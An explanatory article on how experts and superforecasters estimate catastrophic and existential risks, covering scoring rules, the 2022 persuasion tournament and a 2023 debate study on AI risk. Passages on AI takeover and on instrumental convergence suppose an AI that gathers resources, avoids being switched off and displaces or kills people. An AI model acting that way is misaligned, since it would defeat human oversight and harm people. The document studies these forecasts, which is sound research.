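# What Changes Opinion on Existential and Catastrophic Risk, and How Risk Forecasts Can Be Tested

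## Catastrophic risk forecasts and how forecasts are scored

A catastrophic risk forecast is a stated probability that a very large disaster, such as a nuclear war, a pandemic or a loss of control over advanced artificial intelligence, will happen before a given date. Anyone who decides how much effort a danger deserves relies on such a probability, often without writing it down. People who do write theirs down disagree widely. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting methods and runs forecasting tournaments, brought together 22 people with opposed views on AI and asked them how likely AI was to cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The worried group said 25% and the sceptical group said 0.1%. *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), an interview with the institute's research director, reports both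 figures.

### What the numbers refer to

The main forecasting studies define a global catastrophe as an event that, within five years, kills more than 10% of the people alive at the start of that period. Today, that would be more than 800 million deaths. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a collapse from which humanity does not recover. Forecasters need resolution criteria, written conditions for deciding whether an event has happened, to make "does not recover" precise. For the 22 debaters, a collapse counted if, for at least a million years, the world economy stayed below $1 trillion a year or the human population stayed below one million. That wording would exclude a future in which AI systems hold all the power while the economy booms and billions of people live on without a say, though many people who worry about AI would call it an existential catastrophe.

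The same people give very different probabilities depending on how much harm an event must cause to count. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports forecasts from a standing panel of AI experts, skilled forecasters and members of the public in May and June 2026. The median expert gave a 62% chance that, by the end of 2050, an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. For an AI-related global catastrophe by 2050, the median expert gave 5% if AI advances rapidly and 1% if it advances slowly. A newspaper could report any of these figures as "the chance of an AI disaster". A figure also means little without a date, since the experts' median for a global catastrophe in the rapid case was 1% by 2030 and 10% by 2100.

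The wording of a question can also affect forecasts. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. Each respondent saw one of three versions, chosen at random, of a question about human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5% for the version about AI advances in general and for the version with a 100-year limit, but 10% for the version only about extinction or disempowerment caused by human inability to control advanced AI. These medians are inconsistent, because one route to an outcome cannot be likelier than all the routes together. Different people answered each version, so no individual contradicted themselves, but the groups were random draws from one population. Perhaps naming a mechanism makes a disaster easier to picture.

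The effect was far larger when the institute surveyed the public. Respondents first gave a median probability of 2% that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The institute then asked them again, this time giving examples of known small probabilities, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of death by lightning, and requesting an answer in the form "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 30 million, about 600,000 times lower.

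It is hard to say which answer is closer to what these people believe, if they hold a definite belief at all. When the team removed the smallest of the examples, Karger told Rodriguez, several respondents chose the lowest number that remained. They may have meant only "very unlikely". AI Impacts, which ran the survey of researchers, argues in its *FAQ* that this doubt hardly applies to the researchers' 5%. Someone who believed 0.0001% but felt obliged to enter a whole number would type 0 or 1. Many respondents also gave 10% or more, which is hard to explain as a clumsy way of writing a tiny fraction. This is a good reply to the charge that the 5% is a slip of notation, but weaker evidence that the 5% is stable, and in 2024 Karger said that the institute had not yet tried the odds format on experts or skilled forecasters. AI Impacts also concedes that nobody can tell how much of the 5% refers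 to literal extinction and how much to disempowerment.

### Superforecasters and domain experts

Studies of catastrophic risk usually compare two groups, each with a different reason to be believed. One group is superforecasters, who are generalists with a proven record of accurate forecasts on short-run questions, mostly geopolitical. The label comes from a programme run by the US intelligence community's research wing from 2011 to 2015. *Improving Geopolitical Risk Assessments* describes the programme's four large tournaments, in which five university teams competed to find the best ways of getting forecasts from crowds. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* reports that the winning team picked its top performers each year and had them work together in elite groups. Their accuracy did not fall back towards the average the following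 year, as it should have if they had only been lucky. This held two years in a row and across hundreds of questions, which is strong evidence of skill on questions of that kind.

A domain expert is a specialist in the subject of the question, such as AI, virology or biosecurity. The case for listening to experts is that they know the mechanisms and see new developments first. A record of forecasting elections and border disputes may be a poor guide to how well someone can forecast a fast-changing technology. But domain experts lack a comparable forecasting record. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* states that its respondents have, as far as the surveyors know, no unusual skill at forecasting.

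The result also depends on who counts as an expert and which experts take part. For the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament on existential risk, two analysts sorted applicants by their publications and work history, and a third helped to settle disagreements. *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that about 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, which pays close attention to extinction risk, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Karger suspects, however, that some of the most alarmed experts were too busy trying to reduce the risks to spend 50 hours forecasting them. Three superforecasters declined to take part because they thought the dangers too slight to be worth the time.

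The median expert in that tournament put the probability of human extinction by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster put it at 1%. Karger warns against settling on a figure between the two, because both groups could be too high or both too low. Almost all the evidence about forecasting skill comes from questions about events that were neither nearly certain nor nearly impossible. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) also acknowledge limits on how well even skilled forecasters can predict rare or unprecedented events. The Forecasting Research Institute found the two groups about equally accurate on the 38 near-term tournament questions that had answers by mid-2025.

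### Calibration and scoring rules

Comparing the accuracy of two groups requires a measure of accuracy, and the most intuitive is calibration. A forecaster is well calibrated if about 10% of the events she gives a 10% chance happen, about 50% of those she gives a 50% chance, and so on. Checking this requires many forecasts, and even perfectly calibrated forecasts can be useless. If it rains on 30% of days in a town, someone who forecasts a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone tell which days are more likely to be rainy.

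A scoring rule grades each forecast once the outcome is known, so that forecasters do best by being both confident and right. Scoring a forecast by the probability it gave to what actually happened, though an obvious choice, rewards exaggeration. Someone who believes an event is 70% likely, and says so, expects a score of 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. If she claims to be certain it will happen, she expects 0.7. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) illustrates this flaw with a similar example. Under a proper scoring rule, forecasters expect their best score when they state what they truly believe. Such rules began in meteorology, according to *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025), and economists now use them to find out what people believe.

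The best known is the Brier score, which dates from 1950. Write *p* for the stated probability, and let *y* be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Then:

Brier score = (*p* − *y*)²

This is a penalty, so lower is better. The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to the actual outcome:

Logarithmic score = ln *p* if the event happens, ln(1 − *p*) if it does not

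It is never above zero, and higher is better. Suppose Ana gives a 70% chance that a bill will pass by the end of June and Ben gives 90%.

| Forecast | Brier, bill passes | Brier, bill fails | Logarithmic, bill passes | Logarithmic, bill fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | −0.36 | −1.20 |
| Ben, 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | −0.11 | −2.30 |

The bill passes, and Ben wins under both rules. He may have known more than Ana, or he may have been overconfident and lucky, and one question cannot tell the two apart. If the true chance was 70%, a long run of similar questions would favour Ana. When an event has a true chance *q* and the forecaster states *p*, the average Brier penalty works out as:

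(*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

The first part is the extra penalty a forecaster receives when *p* differs from *q*. The second part comes from the uncertainty in the event itself, which no forecaster can avoid. With *q* at 70%, Ana's average penalty is 0.21 and Ben's is 0.25. This gap is small compared with how much the penalty on any single question varies with the outcome, so tournaments need many questions to separate good forecasters from lucky ones.

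Proper scoring rules also give worse scores to forecasts that contradict each other. *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (2007) shows that for any set of forecasts that breaks the laws of probability, some consistent set scores better however events turn out. If one person gave the AI researchers' median forecasts, 5% for disaster from AI by any route and 10% for disaster through loss of control, they would be inconsistent because the first event includes the second. If no disaster came, the two Brier penalties would add up to 0.0125. Forecasts of 7.5% for both would reduce the total to 0.01125. They would also have a lower total penalty than the original pair if disaster came through loss of control or by some other AI route.

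Published scores are not always on the same scale. Some researchers add the squared errors for "happens" and "does not happen", which doubles the figures above and gives Ana 0.18. The logarithmic score also varies, and *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (2025) gives a general form that allows any added constant and any positive multiplier.

The choice of scoring rule matters more for small probabilities. If an event happens after one forecaster gave it 0.1% and another gave it 0.0001%, their Brier penalties are almost identical, at 0.998 and 0.999998, but their logarithmic scores are −6.9 and −13.8. *Inducing Honest Reporting Without Observing Outcomes* (2013) points out that the logarithmic score has no lower limit, so a forecaster who gives zero probability to something that then happens scores minus infinity. Neither rule can score a forecast until the outcome is known, which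 will take decades for a forecast about 2100.

### Base rates and conditional forecasts

A good forecaster usually begins with a base rate, the frequency with which events of a given kind have happened in the past. In the interview, Karger asked Rodriguez for an American's chance of dying from a bee or wasp sting. Rodriguez guessed below 1 in a million. Karger then mentioned that the chance for lightning is about 1 in 300,000, and Rodriguez, reasoning that stings probably kill more people than lightning does, moved to 1 in 70,000. The answer is around 1 in 50,000, so one relevant frequency had helped Rodriguez correct a guess that was at least twenty times too low to one that was roughly right. Human extinction has no such frequency, so forecasters must argue about which past events, if any, resemble it.

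A conditional forecast gives the probability of one event on the assumption that another has happened. In the institute's 2026 panel, for example, the median expert gave an AI-related global catastrophe by 2100 a 10% chance if AI progress up to 2030 is rapid and a 2% chance if it is slow. An overall forecast is the average of such conditional forecasts, weighted by how likely each condition is. If these were the only two possibilities and someone gave rapid progress a 30% chance, their overall forecast should be 0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 2% = 4.4%. Two people can therefore agree on both conditional forecasts and still differ overall if one expects faster progress. The gap between 10% and 2% is also an imperfect measure of the harm that speed itself would do, since a world with rapid progress may differ in other ways, such as how much governments spend on AI.

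### Timelines, risk and priority

A belief about how fast AI will advance, often called a timeline, is separate from a belief about how likely catastrophe is. Among the 22 debaters, the sceptics saw a 90% chance, and the worried group an 88% chance, that by 2100 there would be AI systems that outperform humans in at least 95% of economically relevant kinds of mental work. Yet the two groups' estimates of the chance that the technology would end in disaster differed by a factor of 250.

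Expectations about AI progress and estimates of catastrophic risk can also change separately. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys of AI researchers, the date by which respondents expected human-level performance moved 13 to 48 years earlier, depending on how the question was phrased. Two extinction questions appeared in both surveys, and their median answers stayed at 5% and 10%. Evidence that AI is advancing faster than expected may therefore leave estimates of catastrophic risk unchanged, although the panel's conditional forecasts show that many experts do see a link.

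The probability of a risk does not settle how much priority it deserves. Someone who puts the chance of human extinction at 0.1%, an expected loss of about 8 million lives, might well want more spent on prevention, while someone who puts it at 25% might think nothing useful can be done. In the 2023 survey, 70% of respondents wanted society to give AI safety research more priority than it had. A majority also called alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want, a very important problem or one of the most important in the field. Yet respondents did not generally think it more valuable to work on today than other problems in AI. Answers about "concern" are even harder to interpret. In the same survey, 86% said the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, but the surveyors acknowledge that they cannot tell whether respondents thought it especially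 likely or especially harmful.

Priority also affects how to measure a change of mind. A sceptic who goes from 0.1% to 0.2% has moved by only a tenth of a percentage point, but has doubled the expected harm in any cost-benefit calculation. A worried expert who drops from 25% to 20% has moved fifty times as far in percentage points, but has cut the expected harm by only a fifth. Karger declines to choose between the two measures because ratios matter when someone multiplies a probability by the size of a harm, while percentage points matter when a policy aims to bring a risk below a fixed level.

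## The 2022 tournament in which experts and forecasters tried to persuade each other

Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute had 89 superforecasters and 80 experts compare their reasons in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), to try to narrow the gap between the two groups. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* says the plan was to bring the groups together, pay for accuracy, and let them converge on good estimates. However, *Forecasting existential risks* (Karger, 2023) reports "large-scale disagreement and minimal convergence of beliefs".

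Earlier tournaments relied on feedback from events such as elections, which let forecasters discover their errors within months and adjust. *Improving judgments of existential risk* argues that debates about the distant future tend to stall because nobody has a reliable way to weigh the competing claims. It calls for tournaments that score forecasts on short-run questions while trying new ways to advance the long-run debates, and the XPT was an attempt at such a tournament.

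### Four stages and two kinds of reward

Every participant had to forecast the main risks for 2030, 2050 and 2100. Each also received a random selection from 45 shorter-run questions, such as spending on the largest AI training run, and could answer more. The organisers had spent about six months defining terms, because earlier writers used "AI risk" for anything from annoyance to extinction. In the XPT, extinction meant that fewer than 5,000 people remained alive, and a catastrophe meant, as usual, the death of at least 10% of humanity.

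Karger described the tournament's four stages in the interview with Rodriguez and Harris. Participants first made forecasts without seeing anyone else's. They then joined teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, with experts from all the fields mixed together, and revised their forecasts. In the third stage, the organisers merged the teams, so that superforecasters and experts worked together after weeks in separate groups. Finally, each team read other teams' forecasts and updated its own again.

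Participants explained their forecasts in writing at every stage, producing more than five million words by the end. Each team also kept a shared page. Williams explains in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* that the page was meant to hold the strongest argument for the team's median forecast, the reasons someone might plausibly go higher or lower, and the main points still in dispute.

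The organisers paid for accuracy and for persuasion. For dates after 2030, with no outcomes to score, they rewarded people for predicting what other experts and superforecasters would say. They rewarded persuasion with cash prizes for the participants whose comments and explanations were voted most useful by their teammates. This gave people a reason to argue well but less reason to listen, since a participant who changed her mind after reading a good argument earned nothing for it. Teammates may also have found an argument more useful when they already agreed with it.

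### What the two groups estimated

The table gives median forecasts for 2100. The experts in each row specialize in that danger, except in the rows for all causes, which include every expert in the tournament.

| Outcome by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Catastrophe from AI | 2% | 12% |
| Catastrophe from an engineered pathogen | 0.8% | 3% |
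| Catastrophe from a natural pathogen | 1% | 0.85% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Extinction from AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Extinction from nuclear war | 0.074% | 0.55% |
| Extinction from an engineered pathogen | 0.01% | 1% |
| Extinction from a natural pathogen | 0.0018% | 0.01% |

Both groups thought AI was the most likely of these dangers to cause extinction. But superforecasters thought nuclear war was more likely to cause a catastrophe, giving it a 4% chance, about twice their figure for AI. This is partly because of the 5,000-person threshold for extinction. Several teams argued that even a hostile AI would have little reason to hunt down people on small islands or in remote forests, so a disaster could kill billions and still fall well short of extinction.

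Although experts gave higher estimates than forecasters for some risks, the two groups gave almost the same probability, about 0.004%, for extinction from causes outside human control, such as asteroid impacts. Geological and astronomical records supply a rough base rate for such events. Karger takes the agreement as a sign that the groups' disagreement about AI comes from something other than general alarm or poor calibration. However, the Forecasting Research Institute found that forecasts were strongly correlated across topics. People who gave high estimates for AI tended to give high ones for nuclear weapons and disease too, which suggests that some of the disagreement is about how fragile the world is.

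The experts and superforecasters were much further apart on what would follow from advanced AI than on when it would arrive. The experts' median date for an advanced AI system, defined by a long list of abilities, was 2046, and the superforecasters' was 2060. AI experts gave a 25% chance that before 2100 the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year, while superforecasters gave 2% to 3%. In the written debates, less worried participants expected progress to slow, were more hopeful about alignment, and thought people would decline to use systems they knew to be dangerous. More worried participants expected people to use such systems more and more as they improved.

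A survey after the tournament helps to separate these disagreements. It asked participants to assume that by 2070 AI could cheaply do any job a person can, or had transformed the economy as deeply. On that assumption, the median superforecaster gave a 1% chance of human extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert gave 6%. Without the assumption, the same people had given 0.225% and 2% for extinction from AI. The assumption therefore narrowed the gap between the two groups only from about ninefold to sixfold.

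The groups still largely agreed about where extra effort should go. Both gave AI the largest share when they divided an additional $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the dangers.

### AI compared with biological risk

In percentage points, the groups were closer on biological risk than on AI. They differed by ten points on an AI catastrophe and by about two on a catastrophe from an engineered pathogen, and the superforecasters were slightly more worried than the experts about natural pathogens. But the ratio between their extinction forecasts was larger for engineered pathogens than for AI. Biorisk experts gave extinction from an engineered pathogen a probability 100 times as high as the superforecasters did, while the experts' probability was about eight times as high for AI.

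The experts' figure in that hundredfold gap comes from a closing survey that only seven biorisk experts answered, so the median is one person's answer. Of the 14 biorisk experts who began the tournament, eight were graduate students. The organisers had also recruited partly through groups concerned with existential risk. When a reader asked about this, the institute agreed that its biorisk experts were probably more worried than, for example, people at a global health security conference, and Williams changed the text to make this clearer.

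The organisers kept catastrophe and extinction from pathogens out of the debates for fear of spreading dangerous ideas, and asked about them only in surveys before and after. Participants debated a milder event, a pathogen killing more than 1% of humanity within five years. For an engineered pathogen, the final median forecasts were 4% among superforecasters and 10.25% among biorisk experts. For other pathogens, they were 3.63% and 8.14%.

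The teams could use historical records to estimate the risk from natural pathogens. Most put the rate of such epidemics at 0.3% to 0.35% a year, which would imply a 20% to 24% chance of another by 2100. They disagreed about which centuries to count and how far to trust old records. Many then lowered the figure because of vaccines, antibiotics and disease surveillance, while others pointed to faster travel and ageing populations. One team noted that many of the worst epidemics had struck people with no previous exposure to a disease, as when smallpox reached the Americas. Few such populations remain in a connected world, so a comparable disaster would probably need a new pathogen. For natural pathogens, the teams were adjusting a similar historical rate, but they had no such rate to start from for AI.

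Even so, the teams could not trace the biological disagreement to particular events. Experts expected 3.4 uses of biological weapons killing at least 1,000 people by 2050, and superforecasters expected two. But the experts' median for attacks killing at least 100,000 was zero, lower than the superforecasters'. Experts also expected slightly fewer deadly laboratory escapes. Williams suggests that participants may not have connected their overall estimates with their estimates for each route to disaster, or that the experts may have had in mind a route the questions left out, such as an AI releasing a pathogen on its own.

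### How far the forecasts moved

The Forecasting Research Institute reports that few participants, even among the most active, changed their minds about the long-run risks, despite the prizes. On the shorter-run questions, too few people gave both an early and a late forecast for the researchers to measure convergence, which Karger calls a flaw in the project.

Between the first and last pathogen surveys, both groups lowered their estimate of extinction from natural pathogens by roughly a factor of ten. Superforecasters lowered their estimate for engineered pathogens by a similar factor, while the experts' estimate rose slightly, so the groups moved apart on this question. Estimates of catastrophe changed much less. Half the biorisk experts had left by the final survey, but Williams reports the same shifts among people who answered both surveys.

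Oddly, the clearest movement came on questions nobody was allowed to discuss. Arguments about the milder pathogen question may have carried over to these, or four months of forecasting may have made people more comfortable with very small numbers. The changes were also tiny in absolute terms. A tenfold fall to 0.0018% is a drop of less than 0.02 percentage points.

### The authors' explanation

In the journal version of the study, Karger and colleagues argue that the lack of movement would be puzzling if participants had been ideal reasoners, who revise their beliefs in proportion to the evidence. It is less puzzling if they were "boundedly rational", with limited time and attention and a tendency to look for evidence that confirmed what they already believed. The prospect of an embarrassing score restrains this tendency on a question about next year, but not on one about 2100, because nobody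 expects to be held to their answer.

Two findings support this account. The people most worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the near future. They also overestimated other participants' long-range forecasts of AI risk.

A rival explanation is that both sides reasoned well from different starting points. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief, can be written in terms of odds:

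new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose a superforecaster puts the probability of extinction from AI at 0.38% and an AI expert puts it at 3%, and both think a new piece of evidence is twice as likely if AI will cause extinction than if it won't. The superforecaster should move to about 0.76% and the expert to about 5.8%. Although they agree about the evidence, the ratio between their forecasts hardly changes, and the gap in percentage points grows.

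This rational deadlock explains why people keep disagreeing better than it explains why neither changes their view, since both people in the example do. If neither does, the debate must have contained little that was new to them, or each must have thought the other's arguments weak. The first explanation is plausible for many experts, who had thought about these risks for years, but less so for superforecasters new to the subject. A well-informed opponent's disagreement is also some evidence in itself, and someone who respects her opponent's judgement should give it weight even when she finds the argument unconvincing.

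Different starting points also don't explain why the most worried participants misjudged what others believed, even though they had months to read those people's forecasts. Looking mainly for agreement would produce this error, but so would a sensible habit of using one's own opinion as a rough guide to other people's.

The contrast between near and distant forecasts fits both explanations. Karger's team compared the third of participants most worried about AI with the third least worried, and found little difference in their short-run forecasts. Perhaps everyone was more disciplined because they expected to be scored. But Karger points out that the early part of an exponential curve is hard to tell from a flat line, so people with opposite views of 2100 could expect much the same over the next two years. A better test would follow the same people on near-term questions where they disagreed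 at first, and see whether they converged. The XPT has too few early forecasts on such questions for this test.

The two findings also concern only the worried side. They leave open why the superforecasters stayed where they were.

### Was the debate good enough?

Participants' accounts suggest a simpler explanation, that much of the debate was poor. One person in the superforecaster group wrote that only about a third of the team joined the discussion, and that one member thought human extinction was impossible unless God decided on it. Another participant saw people give an event a higher probability of happening by 2030 than by 2050, which cannot be right. Others were more positive and thought the best discussions came in the later stages. Each saw only a small part of the tournament, and people with complaints may be more likely to write about it.

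The same participant denied being a superforecaster, and another suspected that the organisers had not been strict in choosing them. According to Williams, every superforecaster had either received the label in a 2015 study or been a top performer in later tournaments run by Good Judgment Inc., a forecasting company. That answers the suspicion in principle, but a good record elsewhere doesn't guarantee effort on a four-month project.

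The format made thorough debate difficult. In the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, one participant recalled spending about 90 minutes on a single initial forecast and often waiting more than a week for feedback, by which time the reasoning was no longer fresh. The participant described the team as a dozen mostly anonymous usernames, many of whose notes looked hastily written. Another participant, Laird, doubted that comment threads could carry such complex arguments and had wanted to set up calls, but accepted that calls would be harder to organise and analyse. A superforecaster who took part thought that 59 questions had spread the arguments too thinly, and would have preferred to concentrate on a few points, such as how suddenly AI might pass from human to superhuman ability.

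Poor engagement can explain only part of the result, because the most active participants hardly changed their views either. But activity is an imperfect measure of the quality of engagement, since someone can write dozens of comments without finding the point on which an opponent's view depends.

Dropout is a weaker explanation. About 51% of experts left before the end, compared with 19% of superforecasters. Many superforecasters therefore had fewer experts to argue with late in the tournament, which must have reduced the chance of persuasion. One commenter suggested that the experts who stayed were unusually open to unorthodox ideas, and so more ready to believe in extinction. If so, this could have raised the experts' estimates, but it doesn't explain why the remaining participants kept their original views. A participant who had raised the dropout issue thought other causes mattered more,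 including strong team identities. The second stage may have encouraged these identities by letting each group settle into its own view before meeting the other.

A lack of AI knowledge may have mattered more. The superforecaster who wanted fewer questions saw little sign that either group knew much about AI beyond what he already knew, and he compared some of the updating to the blind leading the blind. By his account, many fellow superforecasters took recent progress for another round of hype. His main success was with someone who believed that machines could not understand cause and effect. He pointed them to the work of Judea Pearl, a computer scientist known for a mathematical theory of causation, which made that obstacle look solvable. The exchange shows how persuasion could work when someone found the specific belief that kept another person's estimate low and knew enough to address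 it. That person probably had other doubts that the two never discussed.

If ignorance of AI were the whole explanation, though, superforecasters should have deferred to the specialists in their merged teams. They may have had reason not to, because an expert in building AI systems has no special knowledge of how governments would respond to a dangerous one, or of whether an AI could defeat the world's armed forces. Some of the disputed questions were closer to those superforecasters usually work on. Both groups also began with much of the same published material, since the question notes listed earlier estimates of AI risk, several of them at 5%. Participants could therefore have considered the best-known opinions before making their first forecasts, which would have left less for the debate to change.

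The statistical treatment has also drawn criticism. The Unjournal, which publishes evaluations of research, issued *Evaluation 1 of "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2024) and, three days later, a second evaluation of the tournament report. It later had the AI model Claude 4.5 compare the report with the journal article, and posted the result below the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement. According to the comparison, some changes may have been made in response to the evaluators, but the article did not adopt several larger suggestions, including a request for more statistical measures and inference. The Unjournal acknowledged that the comparison might be mistaken or the suggestions unwarranted, and invited the authors to respond. More statistics could show how precisely the XPT measured the lack of movement, but not whether better conversations would have produced more movement.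 To investigate that, the institute ran a study in 2023 with fewer people, a single subject and more hours of argument.

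## Eight weeks of debate between AI-risk sceptics and worried experts

The 2023 study was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents must describe each other's views fairly and look together for evidence that would change their minds. It ran through April and May. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2025) published the results in the journal *Risk Analysis* as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, after a longer report, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*.

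Eleven of the 22 participants were sceptics, nine of them superforecasters and two domain experts. In the 2022 tournament they had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1%, and had stood out for their reasoning and willingness to cooperate. The other 11 were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the subject, and the organisers expected them to put the chance of an AI existential catastrophe above 10%. The organisers began their search for this group with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the study.

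The organisers addressed several complaints about the tournament. Participants concentrated on AI. Moderators started forum threads on the main points of dispute and stepped in when exchanges became combative. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, in which both had to summarise the other's view. The sceptics also read Holden Karnofsky's essay series *Most Important Century* and other material on AI risk, and most attended question sessions with specialists from DeepMind, a British government research agency and Open Philanthropy. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

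### Small shifts, partly because of the news

The sceptics' median estimate of the probability of an AI existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. The rise in the median overstates how far the sceptics moved, because five raised their forecasts, four lowered them and one more corrected a typing error. Their mean fell from 0.54% to 0.46%. In the worried group, six people lowered their forecasts and nobody raised one.

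Many participants did not credit the arguments for their change of mind. GPT-4 had just come out, and governments and the public were starting to react. Three of the six worried participants who became less worried pointed to this reaction. One went from 60% to 30%, partly because so many leading figures now took the danger seriously. Of the other three, one had learned more about how often other species died out after humans arose, one had moved some probability from catastrophe to a takeover by AI, and one gave no reason. The study had no comparison group that followed the news without debating, so we can't tell how much of the drop from 25% to 20% would have happened without the debate.

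### Did the two sides understand each other?

In a closing survey, Rosenberg and colleagues asked everyone for the three best arguments on each side, because some readers of the tournament results had suspected that superforecasters had never properly absorbed the case for AI risk, or that experts had spent too little time with thoughtful sceptics. Both groups described their opponents' views correctly. The sceptics said the worried group thought that alignment was technically hard, that AI was progressing very fast, and that competition would make developers careless. The worried group said sceptics thought it would be very difficult to kill everyone and distrusted theoretical arguments without real examples.

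The match was not perfect. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary noticed that the sceptics missed the first argument on the worried group's list, that many things must go right for humanity to survive. The published summary of what the worried group wrote also omits two of the sceptics' points, that 2100 is too soon and that there is little evidence that an AI would want to harm large numbers of people, though some worried participants mentioned elsewhere in the survey how long it takes to put AI to use.

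In the report's opening summary, Rosenberg and colleagues call this "moderate" evidence against misunderstanding as the explanation, but in the conclusion they call it "strong". "Moderate" seems right, because someone can list an argument without seeing why others find it compelling, and the researchers accept that there may be a deeper kind of understanding that takes longer to reach. The sceptics hardly changed their views, even though only they had assigned reading and they put in more than twice as many hours as the worried group. That imbalance made the study a better test of whether the worried side's case could persuade sceptics than of the reverse.

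### Disagreement about when, and about how bad

Different expectations about the next few years explained little of the disagreement, since even one of the best questions about events before 2030 would be expected to close only about 5% of the gap. The two sides came much closer when Rosenberg and colleagues asked about the next thousand years and a wider range of harms. They defined severe harm as AI causing human extinction, halving the population, or leaving people so badly off that they rated their lives below 4 out of 10 on average.

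| Median forecast | Sceptics | Worried group |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI kills more than 60% of humanity by 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| Severe harm by 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| Severe harm between 2100 and 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| Severe harm between 2200 and 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| Severe harm at some point in the thousand years | 30% | 40% |

Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that the groups expect a similar amount of trouble but at different times. The table only partly supports this, because both the range of harms and the period changed at once. Widening the range of harms while keeping the date at 2100 cuts the ratio between the groups from about 170 to less than five, but increases the gap from 20 to 27 percentage points. Only the longer period reduces the gap, to ten points. The sceptics' 30% is also uncertain. Their medians for the three periods add up to almost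 40%, which can happen with medians but suggests that they had no firm number in mind for the year 3023.

Asked when AI would displace humans as the main force deciding what happens in the world, the median worried participant said 2045 and the median sceptic said 2450. Three sceptics said never. Yet both groups expected AI to outperform people in nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. The sceptics gave several reasons for the long delay after that. Many important tasks might still need people, as had happened with self-driving cars, and physical skills would probably take longer to develop than mental ones. Society might also choose not to use such systems widely or find them too expensive, an outcome to which the median sceptic gave a 20% chance, compared with 4% in the worried group.

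The groups also disagreed about what goals an AI would pursue. The worried group's estimate of the chance that people would use AI to cause extinction by 2100 was about 17 times the sceptics' (0.5% against 0.03%), but its estimate of the chance that an AI would do it intentionally was 600 times theirs (12% against 0.02%). Many in the worried group relied on instrumental convergence, the idea that almost any goal gives an intelligent system reasons to gather resources and avoid being switched off. On this view, an AI could wipe people out without hostility, by using what they need to live. Sceptics replied that the range of possible goals is enormous, that violence takes resources and is risky for whoever uses it, and that nobody had shown such behaviour in a real system. One sceptic pointed out that no society has tried to kill every cockroach, even though people dislike them.

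### Different starting points

Some of the disagreement went beyond AI. Sceptics tended to start from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group started from the fact that many other large animals died out on most continents after humans arrived. Both groups accepted that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about whether the extraordinary claim was that AI would end a species hundreds of thousands of years old or that humans would survive alongside something smarter than themselves.

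Rosenberg and colleagues also found that the worried group was more willing to trust theoretical arguments with many steps. Sceptics objected that long chains of events rarely happen as predicted. But one worried participant noticed that both sides were multiplying probabilities along a chain and disagreed about which outcome required it. Suppose four things must happen before AI destroys humanity, and each has a 50% chance once the earlier ones have happened. The risk of extinction is then about 6%. If four things must instead go right for humanity to survive, with the same chances, the risk is about 94%. The estimate therefore depends on whether survival or extinction is assumed to be the default, and multiplying the probabilities doesn't show which assumption is correct.

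Readers of the institute's summary argued about whether a taste for long arguments explains anything. One said it counts as a difference in worldview only if the worried group also reasons this way about other subjects. If they do so only about AI, it may be special pleading. Another thought the worried position requires longer arguments, because a sceptic can point out that nothing like this has ever happened, while someone predicting a break with the past has to explain why it will come. A third agreed but thought this didn't help the worried side, because long arguments about the future are usually wrong and this one had failed to persuade people chosen for their forecasting records. Those records are a fair reason to respect the sceptics' judgement, but they come from questions about the next year or two, where assuming slow change usually works.

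The two groups could also have wanted different things, in which case no evidence would have brought them together. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025), in *Why They Disagree*, looked for such differences in interviews from the Lex Fridman podcast, whose guests have included many prominent AI researchers. They had several language models break the guests' arguments into steps and label each step as a definition, a current fact, a forecast, a claim about causes or a value judgement. They compared 87 optimistic conclusions about existential risk with 106 pessimistic ones and found that the two sides differed mainly over causes and forecasts. Yann LeCun, who thinks the dangers are overstated, and Roman Yampolskiy, who thinks advanced AI cannot be controlled, agreed that extinction would be unacceptable and agreed about what AI could currently do. They disagreed about how fast it would improve and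 whether people could recover from a failure. An earlier version of the paper traced the dispute over existential risk to whether the behaviour of a complex system comes from its design or emerges unplanned.

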